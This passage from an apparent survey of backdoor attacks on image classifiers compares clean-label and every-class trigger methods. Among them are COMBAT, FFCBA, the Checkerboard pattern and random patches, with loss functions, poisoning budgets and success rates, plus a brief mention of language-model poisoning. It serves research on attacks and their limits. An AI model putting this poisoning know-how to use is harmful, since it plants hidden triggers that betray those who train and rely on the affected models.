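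Saha and colleagues also tested 20 classes from ImageNet, adding 400 altered images to a target class of about 1,100. When the model had to misclassify images from only one source class, the attack success rate was 69.3%. When the images could come from any other class, it fell to 30.7%, compared with 5% for random guessing. They attribute the drop to images from 19 classes varying too much for a few hundred altered images to represent them all in the network's features.

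The networks and methods in that test are now old, so its figures are weak evidence of what attackers can do today. But an every-class attack always has to handle images from any source, for all the targets at once.

### Triggers learned on a stand-in model

In *Narcissus* (2022), Zeng, Pan and colleagues describe an attack that needs only examples of the target class and alters at most 0.05% of the training data. It uses a surrogate model to find one noise pattern that strengthens that class's features. They report success rates 30 to 64 times as high as those of earlier clean-label attacks. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the earlier attacks must have succeeded less than about 3% of the time in those tests.

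Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *COMBAT*, replace the fixed pattern with a generator that makes different noise for each image. They train it in alternation with a surrogate classifier, which learns from clean images and from triggered images of the target class, as the victim later will. This resembles Marksman's training, but all of it takes place on the attacker's own computer before the victim starts. Let $f$ be the surrogate, $h$ a classifier trained only on clean data, $G(x)$ the image with its trigger, $n(x)$ the added noise, $y$ the true class and $c$ the target. The generator minimises

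$$\ell(f(G(x)),\,c) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\|n(x)\|_2 \;+\; \lambda_2\,\ell(h(G(x)),\,y)$$

The first term makes the trigger work on the surrogate and the second keeps it small. The third requires the clean classifier to keep recognising the true class, so that the generator can't succeed by producing adversarial examples. Without this third term, the triggers fooled a network that had never seen poisoned data 91.3% of the time. Adding it cut that rate to 6.6%, while the triggers fooled a poisoned network 97.7% of the time, so almost all of COMBAT's success with one target comes from a backdoor.

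Huynh and colleagues compared clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, and Yang, Huang and colleagues later reran several of them in *Checkerboard* (2026). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for one target class.

| Attack | 2,500 images (Huynh and colleagues) | 500 images (Yang, Huang and colleagues) | 25 images (Huynh and colleagues) | 20 images (Yang, Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
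| Label-consistent | 65.7% | 23.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Narcissus | 89.1% | 50.1% | 47.9% | 0.5% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 92.2% | 72.3% | 6.1% |

A difference of five images is much too small to explain the gap between the last two columns. Huynh and colleagues let the noise change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 in the 25-image test, while Yang, Huang and colleagues allowed only ten. Narcissus normally triples the strength of its noise at test time, but Huynh and colleagues left this step out for fairness. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, report an ASR of 96.1% for Narcissus with only two altered images, chosen because they were hard to classify. A success rate for these attacks is hard to interpret without knowing the strength of the trigger in training and at test time.

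### Two tests of COMBAT with many targets

Huynh and colleagues extended COMBAT to every class of CIFAR-10. The generator takes the target class as a second input, and the attacker adds noise to images from all ten classes, using the noise for each image's own class. The mean attack success rate was 99.1%. Benign accuracy was 92.5%, about two points below the clean model in their other CIFAR-10 experiments.

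Yin and colleagues report nearly the opposite. When they extended COMBAT and Narcissus to several targets, the average ASR was 15.3% for COMBAT and 11.1% for Narcissus. They also write that nobody had carried out a successful clean-label attack on several targets, which overlooks the result in the COMBAT paper.

The two teams tested different ways of extending an attack to multiple classes. Yin and colleagues used different random seeds to get triggers for the different classes. They presumably ran each method separately for each class, so nothing in the training compared one class's trigger with another's. Huynh and colleagues rejected using a separate generator for each class because it would take too many computing resources. They instead trained a single generator against a surrogate that was learning all ten triggers at once. If the surrogate confuses two triggers, the generator's loss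 rises, which pushes the generator to make them more distinct.

The budgets may also have differed, though neither team states one for its test. Huynh and colleagues altered 5% of the dataset in their main single-target experiments. Yin and colleagues altered 0.4% for their own attack, which is 20 images per class on CIFAR-10. If Yin and colleagues gave COMBAT and Narcissus the same budget, both would probably have failed even with a single target, since Yang, Huang and colleagues measured success rates of only 6.1% and 0.5% with 20 images.

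This weakens Yin and colleagues' conclusion. They take the low scores to confirm that noise triggers for different classes are too similar, but a shortage of altered images could have produced the same scores. They also don't name the dataset or the number of target classes. With ten classes, 11.1% is close to chance, but with 100 it would be about eleven times chance.

The successful test covers only one dataset, with ten classes, and Huynh and colleagues report the check on an unpoisoned network only for the single-target attack. Still, it is direct evidence that a clean-label attack can reach every class of a small dataset, and the failure of separately made triggers doesn't contradict that. Measuring how much the joint generator contributes would require running both extensions on the same dataset with the same number of altered images.

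### FFCBA's four requirements

Yin and colleagues built *FFCBA* around four properties that they think triggers must have in a clean-label attack on every class. They train a generator with three loss terms to produce triggers with these properties.

| Requirement | What it means | Loss term meant to secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The network learns the trigger even though the image already fits its label | Output |
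| Consistency within a class | All triggers for one class have similar features, so the network can learn what they have in common | Latent |
| Specificity between classes | Triggers for different classes have clearly different features | Output |
| Correlation with natural features | The trigger resembles the ordinary features of its class, so clean images also help the network learn it | Output |

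The fourth requirement is close to Huang and Wong's idea of a positive trigger and is meant to reduce the number of altered images. Consistency addresses a weakness of their method, whose noise varies from image to image.

FFCBA has two variants, and both produce their noise with an autoencoder like Marksman's. In the Feature-Spanning Backdoor Attack (FSBA), the attacker first damages a training image by using a wavelet transform to add amplified fine detail from another, randomly chosen image. A surrogate classifier then recognises the original class much less often. The autoencoder learns to produce noise that makes the surrogate recognise that class again.

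When the attack begins, the attacker applies this noise to undamaged images of the class without changing their labels. Yin and colleagues reason that noise strong enough to overcome the damage must be stronger than the image's own features, because the damage had already overcome those. This doesn't quite follow, because the autoencoder receives the damaged image as input and could learn to cancel the added detail without producing any strong features of the class.

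The loss for FSBA shows how they try to get more than that. Let $\tilde{x}$ be a damaged image of class $k$, $T$ the noise, $f$ the surrogate, $\phi$ the output of its second-to-last layer, and $m_k$ the average of $\phi$ over class $k$. With $p$ as the chosen PSNR limit, the autoencoder minimises

$$\alpha\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}+T),\,k) \;+\; \beta\,\|\phi(\tilde{x}+T) - m_k\|_1 \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{p - \text{PSNR}(\tilde{x},\,\tilde{x}+T)}{p}$$

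The output loss, weighted by $\alpha$, favours noise that makes the surrogate predict class $k$. Any image on the right side of the boundary satisfies this loss, and boundaries are loose when there are few classes, so the latent loss, weighted by $\beta$, pulls the images towards the centre of their class. Cancelling the damage would only return an image to its original position, which may not be near the centre. The visual loss, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the noise faint, and a separate limit restricts the change to any one pixel.

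FSBA trains the noise for each class only on images of that class. This is quick, but the noise depends on the surrogate model, and Yin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows what kind of model the victim will use. An attacker who can change only the training data therefore cannot carry out FSBA.

The Feature-Migrating Backdoor Attack (FMBA) drops this assumption and trains the autoencoder in two stages. In the first, the autoencoder learns noise that moves images from all the other classes into class $k$, using the same three losses. There are far more of these images than images of class $k$, and they are the kind that the attacker will later want to misclassify. In the second stage, the autoencoder trains on images of class $k$, because the attacker will alter these in the training set. This stage leaves out the visual loss to focus training on the features.

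### FFCBA's results

Yin and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and tested two victims, another ResNet-18 and a VGG19. They altered 0.4% of each dataset. Each pair of figures in the table lists the ResNet-18 victim first, then the VGG19. ASR is the mean over all classes, and accuracy loss is in percentage points.

| Dataset | Classes | FSBA: ASR | FSBA: accuracy loss | FMBA: ASR | FMBA: accuracy loss |
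|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.8% / 99.9% | 1.2 / 0.3 | 99.9% / 99.9% | 1.2 / 0.5 |
| Animals90 | 90 | 99.3% / 100% | 0.0 / 0.1 | 99.8% / 99.5% | 0.6 / 0.0 |
| ImageNet100 | 100 | 100% / 99.9% | 1.9 / 1.0 | 99.4% / 99.3% | 1.3 / 0.1 |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that correct labels rule out an every-class attack. On ImageNet100, a rate of 0.4% is only about five altered images per class. In the same experiments, the dirty-label Universal Backdoor had a similar ASR with 0.62% of the data altered. An attacker with a good surrogate seems to lose almost nothing by leaving the labels correct, at least with up to 100 classes. FMBA also worked on several other architectures.

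The actual poisoning rate on Animals90 may have been higher than 0.4%. The dataset has 90 classes, so a rate of 0.4% provides one altered image per class only if the training set has at least 22,500 images. Nearly all the reported accuracies on this dataset are multiples of a ninth of a percentage point, which suggests a test set of just 900 images, and a training set 25 times as large would be unusual.

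The tests on unpoisoned networks showed that FMBA's triggers sometimes work without a backdoor. FMBA has no term like the one COMBAT uses to discourage this.

An ablation on CIFAR-10, with the VGG19 as the victim, shows what each loss contributes.

| Loss removed | FSBA: ASR | FMBA: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Output | 64.7% | 95.5% |
| Latent | 82.7% | 96.0% |
| Visual | 99.9% | 100% |

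FSBA clearly needs both the output loss and the latent loss. FMBA loses only about four points when either one is removed, although the output loss is supposed to secure three of the four requirements, including specificity. The two losses seem to have much the same effect in FMBA. An image near the centre of a class will usually also be on the right side of its boundary, and in a good classifier the centres of ten classes are far apart. The experiment shows that the losses are useful but doesn't test the four requirements separately.

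The visual loss made the noise much fainter and had little effect on the ASR. FMBA's PSNR rose from 21.3 decibels without the loss to 33.5 at the highest weight tested, and its ASR stayed at 100% after rounding. FSBA's PSNR rose from 22.4 to 32.5 decibels, and its ASR fell by less than one point.

### The assumption that all classes are equally strong

FMBA's first stage learns noise that can hide the features of a dog and replace them with those of a cat. But a clean-label attack adds this noise to pictures of cats, where the network will learn it only if the noise is stronger than the cat's own features. Yin and colleagues argue that it usually will be, because different classes have features of about the same strength, so noise that can hide a dog's features can also hide a cat's.

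They state the assumption as a claim about adding two images. If $x_a$ comes from class $a$ and $x_b$ from class $b$, a well-trained network should be about equally likely to put the sum $x_a + x_b$ into either class, provided the classes have equal numbers of images. Their proof uses the kernel regression from SFIBA's lemma, where training images vote on each new image. Let $\lambda_a$ be the factor by which $x_a$ matches images of its own class better than those of class $b$, and let $\lambda_b$ be the corresponding factor for $x_b$. If images of all classes have similar overall brightness, the votes for the sum come out as

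$$\frac{\text{votes for } a}{\text{votes for } b} \approx \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_b}$$

Yin and colleagues get a ratio of 1 because they use a single $\lambda$ for both images. Using the same factor for both already assumes that the two classes are equally strong, which is what they set out to prove. If pictures of zebras match one another closely and pictures of cats don't, the zebra will dominate the sum.

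The proof also requires an image to be about equally similar to every image of a given class. Yin and colleagues say this holds for some datasets, such as MNIST and GTSRB. Digits and traffic signs do look much alike within a class, but FFCBA's experiments instead use photographs of animals and objects, which vary far more. Turner and colleagues' baseline test is also evidence against the assumption, since one class of CIFAR-10 was noticeably easier to target than the others.

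The attack can work even if the assumption is false, because the second stage trains the noise directly on images of the target class, which should correct much of what the first stage gets wrong. Omitting the second stage would show how far the assumption holds, since the noise would then have to work on those images without being trained on them.

### Checkerboard and the cost of covering every class

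FFCBA needs a surrogate, and so do Narcissus and COMBAT. Yang, Huang and colleagues show how far a clean-label attack can get without one. They look for a fixed pattern that stands out as much as possible from the ordinary variation in photographs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how pixels vary together, and the attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ with strength $\alpha$, the separation between clean and triggered images is

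$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

A pattern scores highly if it changes images in a way that natural images seldom vary. Calculating $\Sigma$ would require data, so they assume only that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. They also make the pattern the same in all three colour channels. With $g_i$ as the pattern's value at pixel $i$, between $-1$ and $1$, the best pattern then makes the sum of $(g_i - g_j)^2$ over all neighbouring pairs as large as possible. Each pair contributes most when one value is $1$ and the other $-1$. A chessboard of single pixels achieves this for every pair at once:

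$$g_{u,v} = (-1)^{u+v}$$

The attacker adds this pattern to images of the target class, changing each pixel by 10 brightness levels on small images and 16 on larger ones. On CIFAR-10, altering 20 images gave an ASR of 95.7%, and altering one gave 74.4%. Networks trained on clean data classified at most 5.2% of triggered images as the target class, so the effect comes from the poisoning.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that a clean-label trigger must resemble its class when few images are altered. A chessboard doesn't resemble an aeroplane or a cat. For one target class on small images, it seems enough for the trigger to be unlike anything else in the data.

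The attack is much harder on larger photographs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR was 83.8% with 520 altered images and only 59.2% with 460. Those 520 images are 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class. The last two columns of the table show what repeating the attack for every class would require. These figures are calculated, not measured, because Yang, Huang and colleagues always attacked one class at a time.

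| Dataset | Classes | Altered images for one class | Share of that class | ASR for that class | Images for all classes | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 8 | 20 | 0.04% | 100% | 160 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.7% | 200 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50 | 10% | 96.4% | 5,000 | 10% |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 520 | 40% | 83.8% | 52,000 | 40% |

A clean-label attacker who targets every class has to alter images in every class, because each class's trigger has to go on images of that class. When classes are equally large, altering 40% of each means altering 40% of the training set. The overall poisoning rate of a single-target attack, here 0.4%, understates how much data an attack on every class must alter, because it counts changes to only one class.

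The calculation also understates the attacker's difficulty, because it assumes that 100 equally good triggers exist. The design rule produces only the chessboard and its negative, and moving the chessboard by one pixel turns it into its negative, so a victim who randomly shifts training images would mix up the two. When Yang, Huang and colleagues tried other patterns on CIFAR-10, also with 20 altered images, vertical stripes had an ASR of 84.0%, horizontal stripes 58.4%, a chessboard of two-by-two blocks 33.9%, and a random pattern of black and white pixels 4.2%. An attacker without a surrogate would run out of good patterns long before reaching 100 classes.

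FFCBA altered the same 0.4% of its 100-class ImageNet subset, or about 520 images, but spread them over all 100 classes and still had a mean ASR above 99%. Its victim models were pretrained, which might have made them easier to attack. That can't explain most of the gap, because three pretrained victims in the Checkerboard experiments had ASRs of only 79% to 85% with 520 altered images in one class. The gap more likely exists because FFCBA's surrogate lets the attacker build triggers from features that the victim will learn anyway. On large photographs, a clean-label attacker who uses those features appears to need only about one-hundredth as many altered images.

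## Why separately chosen triggers fail: too few samples, interference or faintness

An attacker without a surrogate like FFCBA's can still pick an unrelated pattern for each class, but such attacks have often failed when there were many classes. Doan and colleagues blame the number of triggers one network has to tell apart, while Yin and colleagues blame similarity between triggers. But many of the failed attacks also trained the network on very few examples of each trigger, or used triggers that were hard to see.

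These explanations lead to different expectations. If the network has too few examples, adding more should make the attack work, however many classes there are. If the triggers interfere, adding classes should weaken the attack even when each class keeps the same number of examples. If the triggers are too faint, making them stronger should make the attack work without adding examples.

### A random patch for every class

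Schneider and colleagues ran the most direct test, as a baseline for their Universal Backdoor. They gave every class of ImageNet-1K its own grid of 30 randomly coloured squares, matching the position and size of the Universal Backdoor's patch. The patterns were unrelated to the classes and to each other. A second baseline blended a random grid over the whole image at 20% strength. They also tested random triggers on larger datasets with 2,000 to 6,000 classes.

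| Classes | Altered images | Altered images per class | Poisoning rate | ASR, random patches | ASR, random blended grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.16% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.39% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 0.62% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.98% | – |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 3 | 0.22% | 0.03% | – |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 2 | 0.15% | 0.02% | – |

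The patches worked with six or more altered images per class and failed with five or fewer. No other column separates the successes from the failures as well. For example, 12,000 altered images were enough for 2,000 classes but too few for 4,000, and poisoning rates of 0.39% and 0.40% gave opposite results.

A network can therefore learn 2,000 unrelated triggers in the same corner of the image. This is strong evidence against the idea that separate triggers fail because they are too numerous or share a location. With eight images per class, the random patches beat the Universal Backdoor's 95.7%. The thousand patches also didn't use up capacity that the network needed for ordinary images, a concern Doan and colleagues had raised. The poisoned network classified 69.4% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 68.5% for a clean one.

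The blended grids, which are fainter, had no effect with the same eight images per class. Eight images are enough for a conspicuous patch, but the number an attacker needs depends on how easily the network picks up the pattern.

A shortage of altered images can't explain one earlier result. Doan and colleagues' PatchMT had an ASR of only 0.3% on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, although a poisoning rate of 10% means about 50 altered images per class.

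### Late learning and early stopping

The jump from 2.1% to 100% between five and eight images per class is abrupt. Schneider and colleagues attribute it to how late the network learns the patches. On ImageNet-1K, where training could last 90 epochs, the network learned them only after about 70. By then it had begun to overfit, meaning that it was fitting peculiarities of individual training images. By contrast, it learned the Universal Backdoor gradually throughout training.

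A plausible reason is that the altered images resemble a handful of mislabelled photographs. Early in training, the network reduces its loss most by learning features that thousands of images share. Once it classifies most images correctly, the few it still gets wrong account for more of the remaining loss. It can memorise these individually or learn the patch, the only thing the altered images of a class have in common. Learning the patch is probably much easier than memorising eight images, but may be little easier than memorising two. Schneider and colleagues did not test this explanation.

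The experiments also used early stopping, which ends training when accuracy stops improving or overfitting begins. So the failures with two and five images per class show only that the network had not learned the patches before training ended, and longer training might have been enough. Adding more altered images helps because the network learns the triggers sooner.

This is a serious weakness for an attacker who can change only the training data, since the victim decides when to stop training. An attack with shared features is much less vulnerable. According to Schneider and colleagues, stopping early enough to prevent the Universal Backdoor would also make the model much less accurate on ordinary images.

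The threshold of about six images is unlikely to hold for other models and training schedules. The ImageNet-1K victim was a ResNet-18, while the others were much deeper ResNet-101s trained for at most 60 epochs. With five altered images per class, the ImageNet-1K network is shown each trigger at most 450 times. With six images per class and 2,000 classes, the ResNet-101 is shown each trigger at most 360 times. The ResNet-101 learned its triggers despite fewer exposures, so its greater depth may be part of the reason.

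The experiments on the three larger datasets used the same architecture and schedule, but the number of images per class falls as the number of classes rises, so one could still argue that 4,000 triggers are too many and interfere with each other. The ImageNet-1K results avoid this problem because the number of triggers stays at 1,000 while the number of images grows.

They still don't rule out interference between the triggers. Competition from 999 other patches may increase the number of images each patch needs. Planting a single random patch in five images, with the same model and schedule, would test this. If that patch also failed, the shortage of images would be the whole explanation.

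### Ten triggers in one dataset

Li, He and colleagues planted ten triggers in CIFAR-10, including a single pixel, the BadNets checkerboard, a slight bending of the image and a photo filter. They trained a ResNet-18 on each trigger alone, at a poisoning rate of 10%, and then on all ten together at the same total rate. The mean ASR was 97.96% for single triggers and 97.95% for the combination, even though each trigger in the combination had only a tenth of the altered images. Benign accuracy was 0.2 points lower with all ten.

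But in this test all ten triggers had the same target class. In another set of runs, each trigger had its own randomly chosen target, which is much closer to an every-class attack. (Each trigger's target must have stayed fixed, because several triggers succeeded 99% of the time, although the published formula seems to draw a new label for every image.) The table gives the mean ASR over the ten triggers and four networks.

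| Altered images per trigger | Same target for all triggers | Random target for each trigger | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98.5% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| 50 | 82.9% | 65.7% | 38.4% |
| 25 | 64.0% | 41.2% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 23.3% | 3.0% |

With 500 images per trigger, the mean was 12 points lower with random targets than with a shared target, mostly because of two triggers. The BadNets checkerboard fell from 100% to 51.6%, and a trigger called Adv fell from 99.8% to 41.8%. The other eight fell by an average of two points, to 96.3%.

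Adv is an adversarially altered version of the same checkerboard. The two success rates add up to 93%, about what we would expect if the network could hardly tell the two triggers apart and classified some of the images as each target. The same thing happened in all four networks. The similarity between the triggers is a better explanation than the one Li, He and colleagues suggest, that fixed patterns are easily influenced by other triggers, because another fixed pattern, the Trojan trigger, still succeeded 99.7% of the time.

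Yin and colleagues describe this interference, but it occurs mostly between triggers that look alike, and random grids of 30 coloured squares seldom do. If PatchMT's patches were small or resembled each other, that could explain why 50 images per class were not enough.

The shortage of images lowered success rates more than the different targets did. Even when all the triggers shared a target, reducing the number of images from 500 to ten lowered the mean ASR from 98.5% to 33.3%. The loss varied widely by trigger. With ten images each, the Dynamic trigger, which a generator adapts to each image, still succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the checkerboard, 5.4% for the bending and 2.4% for the photo filter. With 500 images, all four had reached at least 98%, so subtle triggers can work as well as obvious ones but need many more examples.

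The all-to-all column falls fastest because the network has to learn ten rules for each trigger, one for each original class, so ten altered images provide only about one example per rule. Li, He and colleagues likewise attribute these failures to weak triggers rather than to triggers overwriting each other.

Li, He and colleagues did observe overwriting in a different experiment, in which they trained a network on one trigger for ten epochs, then added the next trigger and continued training. The single-pixel trigger's ASR fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after they added the checkerboard, and to 2.5% after they added the Trojan trigger. Some triggers also activated other triggers' backdoors. For instance, the Trojan trigger activated Dynamic's backdoor 93.7% of the time, which they attribute to similar pixel patterns.

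The overwriting resembles what might happen when several attackers tamper with a model in turn, but it is weak evidence about a single poisoned dataset, where the network sees all the triggers from the start. Cross-activation matters more, because in an every-class attack it would make the network assign images to the wrong target class.

### How much stronger a trigger must be when it has fewer examples

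If subtle triggers need more examples, an attacker with few examples needs stronger triggers. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate this trade-off for a very simple model. The data points fall into two classes, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around its average. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts each point a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction and gives it the other label. The shift is the trigger, and $\alpha$ is its strength.

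The classifier is a single artificial neuron, with weights $w$, a constant $c$ and one squared feature:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

Seddik and Seddik compare two cases. In the first, $\beta$ is zero and the classifier is linear, which approximates a large network whose internal features hardly change during training. In the second, the classifier has learned a feature $u$ that responds to the trigger, and training determines $\beta$.

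In the linear case, the altered points tilt the weights by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test point lies a distance $\alpha$ along the same direction, so its score changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. In the second case, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$ and the squared feature contributes another factor of $\alpha^2$, so the change is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the ASR constant as $\pi$ shrinks, the attacker has to keep these products constant:

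$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{ without feature learning}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{ with it}$$

Seddik and Seddik call this relation the budget curve. Suppose an attacker divides a fixed number of altered images evenly among 1,000 triggers instead of using them all for one. Without feature learning, each trigger would have to be $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, times as strong. With feature learning, the factor is the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6. A trigger that worked alone with a change of eight brightness levels would therefore need a change of 253 levels, almost the full range, without feature learning and 45 levels with it.

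The calculation is only a rough guide for every-class attacks, because the theorem covers two classes and one trigger. It doesn't account for triggers being confused with each other, or helping each other as the Universal Backdoor's do. It also assumes unlimited data, so only the fraction of altered points matters, not their number. This assumption doesn't fit the language models of Souly and colleagues well, since 250 documents were enough at every model size. Seddik and Seddik propose their result as a mechanism for that finding, but their formula still requires a trigger about twice as strong when there is 20 times as much clean text.

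Under the formula, ASR also rises gradually with the number of altered points, with no abrupt threshold. With the class separation in Seddik and Seddik's example, 1.6 times as many altered points would raise an ASR of 20% to about 29%. But with the random patches, the same 1.6-fold increase, from five to eight images per class, raised ASR from 2.1% to 100%.

Seddik and Seddik checked the exponents on pairs of image classes, such as the digits 3 and 8 or ships and birds. But they drew their data from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, so the close agreement is better evidence for the algebra than for how real photographs behave. They also trained neural networks with and without feature learning, and a weaker trigger was always enough when the network learned features. Their tests poisoned at least 1% of a class. In an attack with eight images per class of ImageNet-1K, each trigger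 appears in 0.0006% of the data, roughly a thousand times less.

The theory is more useful for what it implies about faintness. The required $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to a quantity $T$, where

$$T^2 = v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

with $v$ as the direction of the trigger and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the data. This is the expression that Yang, Huang and colleagues maximised to arrive at their chessboard, and it rewards changes that are rare in natural images. (Seddik and Seddik's commentary has this the wrong way round: it describes triggers as cheaper in directions where the data vary a lot.)

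This could explain why random patches worked and random blended grids didn't, even though both probably change the pixels by about the same total amount. Photographs often differ in the brightness or tint of large areas, which is what a blended grid changes, but they rarely contain a block of sharp-edged squares eight pixels wide. A trigger's strength should therefore be measured against the ordinary variation in photographs, which PSNR doesn't do.

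Faintness alone can also make clearly distinct triggers fail, as it did with SFIBA's weakened triggers and IU's unconnected ones. Raising the PSNR of IU's triggers from 26 to 30 decibels made most of them fail, although it weakens the pattern only by a factor of 1.6. The attacker might make up for this by altering more images per class, but nobody has tested it. If the budget curve applied, the attack would need about 50 images per class with feature learning, or 20 without it, instead of eight.

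### What more classes demand of each trigger

A trigger has to raise its target's score above the score of every other class, and with more classes, it is more likely that one of them still scores higher. The budget curve does not account for this effect, which Lin and colleagues estimate in their theoretical account of IU.

Let $v_y$ be the average change that the trigger for class $y$ makes to the output of the network's second-to-last layer. Let $w_k$ be the weights that the last layer uses to calculate the score of class $k$. The trigger then raises the score of $y$ relative to $k$ by

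$$\Delta_{y,k} = (w_y - w_k)^\top v_y$$

With $K$ classes there are $K-1$ of these gains, and the smallest is the most likely to cause a failure. If the gains have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Lin and colleagues estimate the smallest as

$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\log(K-1)}$$

where the logarithm is natural. For this to be positive, the mean has to exceed 2.1 standard deviations with ten classes and 3.7 with 1,000. With 6,000 classes the figure is 4.2. A fainter trigger lowers the mean, and a trigger that also raises the scores of some wrong classes increases the deviation, so the formula has room for both faintness and interference.

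The requirement grows slowly with the number of classes. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 classes raises it by only 5%, which is consistent with random patches succeeding at both sizes. Once there are already many classes, adding more therefore makes the attack only modestly harder by itself.

The estimate assumes that the gains vary like independent draws from one distribution in which extreme values are rare. The gains for real classes aren't independent, since a trigger that raises the score of one breed of dog will probably raise the scores of other breeds. The estimate also ignores the image's original scores. A photograph of a cat starts with a much higher score for "cat" than for "lorry", so a small positive gain for "lorry" doesn't change the classification.

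Lin and colleagues measured the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ for triggers of different visibility, at a poisoning rate of 0.62% on ImageNet-1K. Without connections between classes, the ratio fell steadily as the triggers became fainter.

| PSNR threshold | $\mu/\sigma$, no connections | ASR, no connections | $\mu/\sigma$, usual connections | ASR, usual connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 4.9 | 83.9% | 6.5 | 93.1% |
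| 28 | 4.3 | 62.6% | 6.4 | 92.0% |
| 30 | 2.7 | 15.1% | 6.2 | 91.3% |
| 32 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 6.5 | 83.4% |
| 34 | 0.5 | 1.1% | 6.2 | 82.0% |

The threshold of 3.7 divides the unconnected triggers fairly well into those that mostly worked and those that mostly failed. It does worse for the connected ones, whose ASR dropped by 11 points while the ratio hardly changed. One set of triggers with many connections had a ratio of only 3.4 and still succeeded 77.6% of the time.

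Lin and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the ASR, $1-(K-1)e^{-(\mu/\sigma)^2/2}$. For a ratio $\mu/\sigma$ of 4.9, the bound is above 99%, but the measured ASR was 83.9%. Either the published ratio is an average and some classes have much lower values, or the assumptions behind the bound are wrong. The ratio is a reasonable indicator of whether triggers are far too weak, but a poor predictor of the ASR.

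### Larger networks and larger triggers

The random-patch results don't show whether the deeper network made 2,000 triggers easier to learn. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that larger networks learn backdoors more easily. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with all-to-all labels. The table gives the ASR.

| Poisoning rate | Epochs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
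|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

Tripling the number of altered images helped the smaller network most, but switching to the larger network also added 30 points when altered images were scarce. Training five times as long added much less. IU shows a similar pattern on ImageNet-1K. Lin and colleagues measured an ASR of 79.4% on a ResNet-50 and 72.0% on a ResNet-18 with two altered images per class, but found no difference with eight. A victim who chooses a larger model for its accuracy may therefore also make triggers more effective when few images are altered.

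Cinà and colleagues found the reverse effect in much simpler classifiers trained on pairs of classes. Strong regularisation, which penalises complicated decision rules, could prevent a classifier from learning the backdoor while keeping its ordinary accuracy high. Fewer settings achieved this when the trigger was twice as wide or more visible.

In *SoK*, a systematic comparison, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) concluded that trigger size has more influence than the poisoning rate. They trained 11,120 backdoored models, varying the poisoning rate and the size, position and colour of the patches. All the models started from pretrained networks, so the result may not hold for training from scratch.

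Size probably also explains why two of the experiments above seem to contradict each other. On ImageNet-1K, random patches worked and blended grids did not. But when Li, He and colleagues repeated their test on 20 ImageNet classes, with a total poisoning rate of 1% and a shared target, a blended picture had an ASR of 65.0% and the BadNets checkerboard only 7.8%. They suspect that full-image triggers are more prominent in larger images. A small checkerboard can easily get lost in a large photograph, whereas the random patches on ImageNet-1K covered 3.8% of the image.

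## Whether a stand-in model is allowed, and how far triggers carry to other models

Random patches need no surrogate model, but most of the attacks that succeeded with fewer altered images or fainter triggers relied on one. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker who can change only the training data may use a surrogate. Even if the attacker may use one, it helps only when triggers designed on it also work on whatever network the victim trains.

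### The dispute over "black-box"

In *SFIBA*, Yin and colleagues call an attack "black-box" if the attacker can change only the training set. They call the Universal Backdoor "gray-box" instead because, in their view, it requires "precise knowledge of the victim model".

Schneider and colleagues describe a different attacker, who has no access to the victim's model and can use only a public classifier, such as a ResNet or CLIP model from Hugging Face, a website that hosts trained models. In their largest experiments, the surrogate was a CLIP vision transformer, and the victims were ResNet-101s, which belong to a different family of networks, trained from scratch. The attack usually succeeded with 4,000 classes, where random patches failed, so the transformer's features helped against a very different network.

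Yin and colleagues may have got their impression from two details. On ImageNet-1K, the surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-18s. Schneider and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the attacker needs a surrogate about as accurate as the victim. But the attacker can have an equally accurate surrogate without knowing anything about the victim.

*FFCBA*, by largely the same team as *SFIBA*, is harder to reconcile with that definition. Yin and colleagues again classify the Universal Backdoor as not black-box, but they classify Narcissus, COMBAT and their own FMBA as black-box, even though all three use surrogate models.

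| Attack | Model used to design the triggers | Data the attacker needs to see | Black-box, according to Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFIBA | None | The images to be altered | Yes |
| Universal Backdoor | A public classifier or CLIP model | 25 labelled images per class | No |
| IU | A public classifier | The training set | Not rated |
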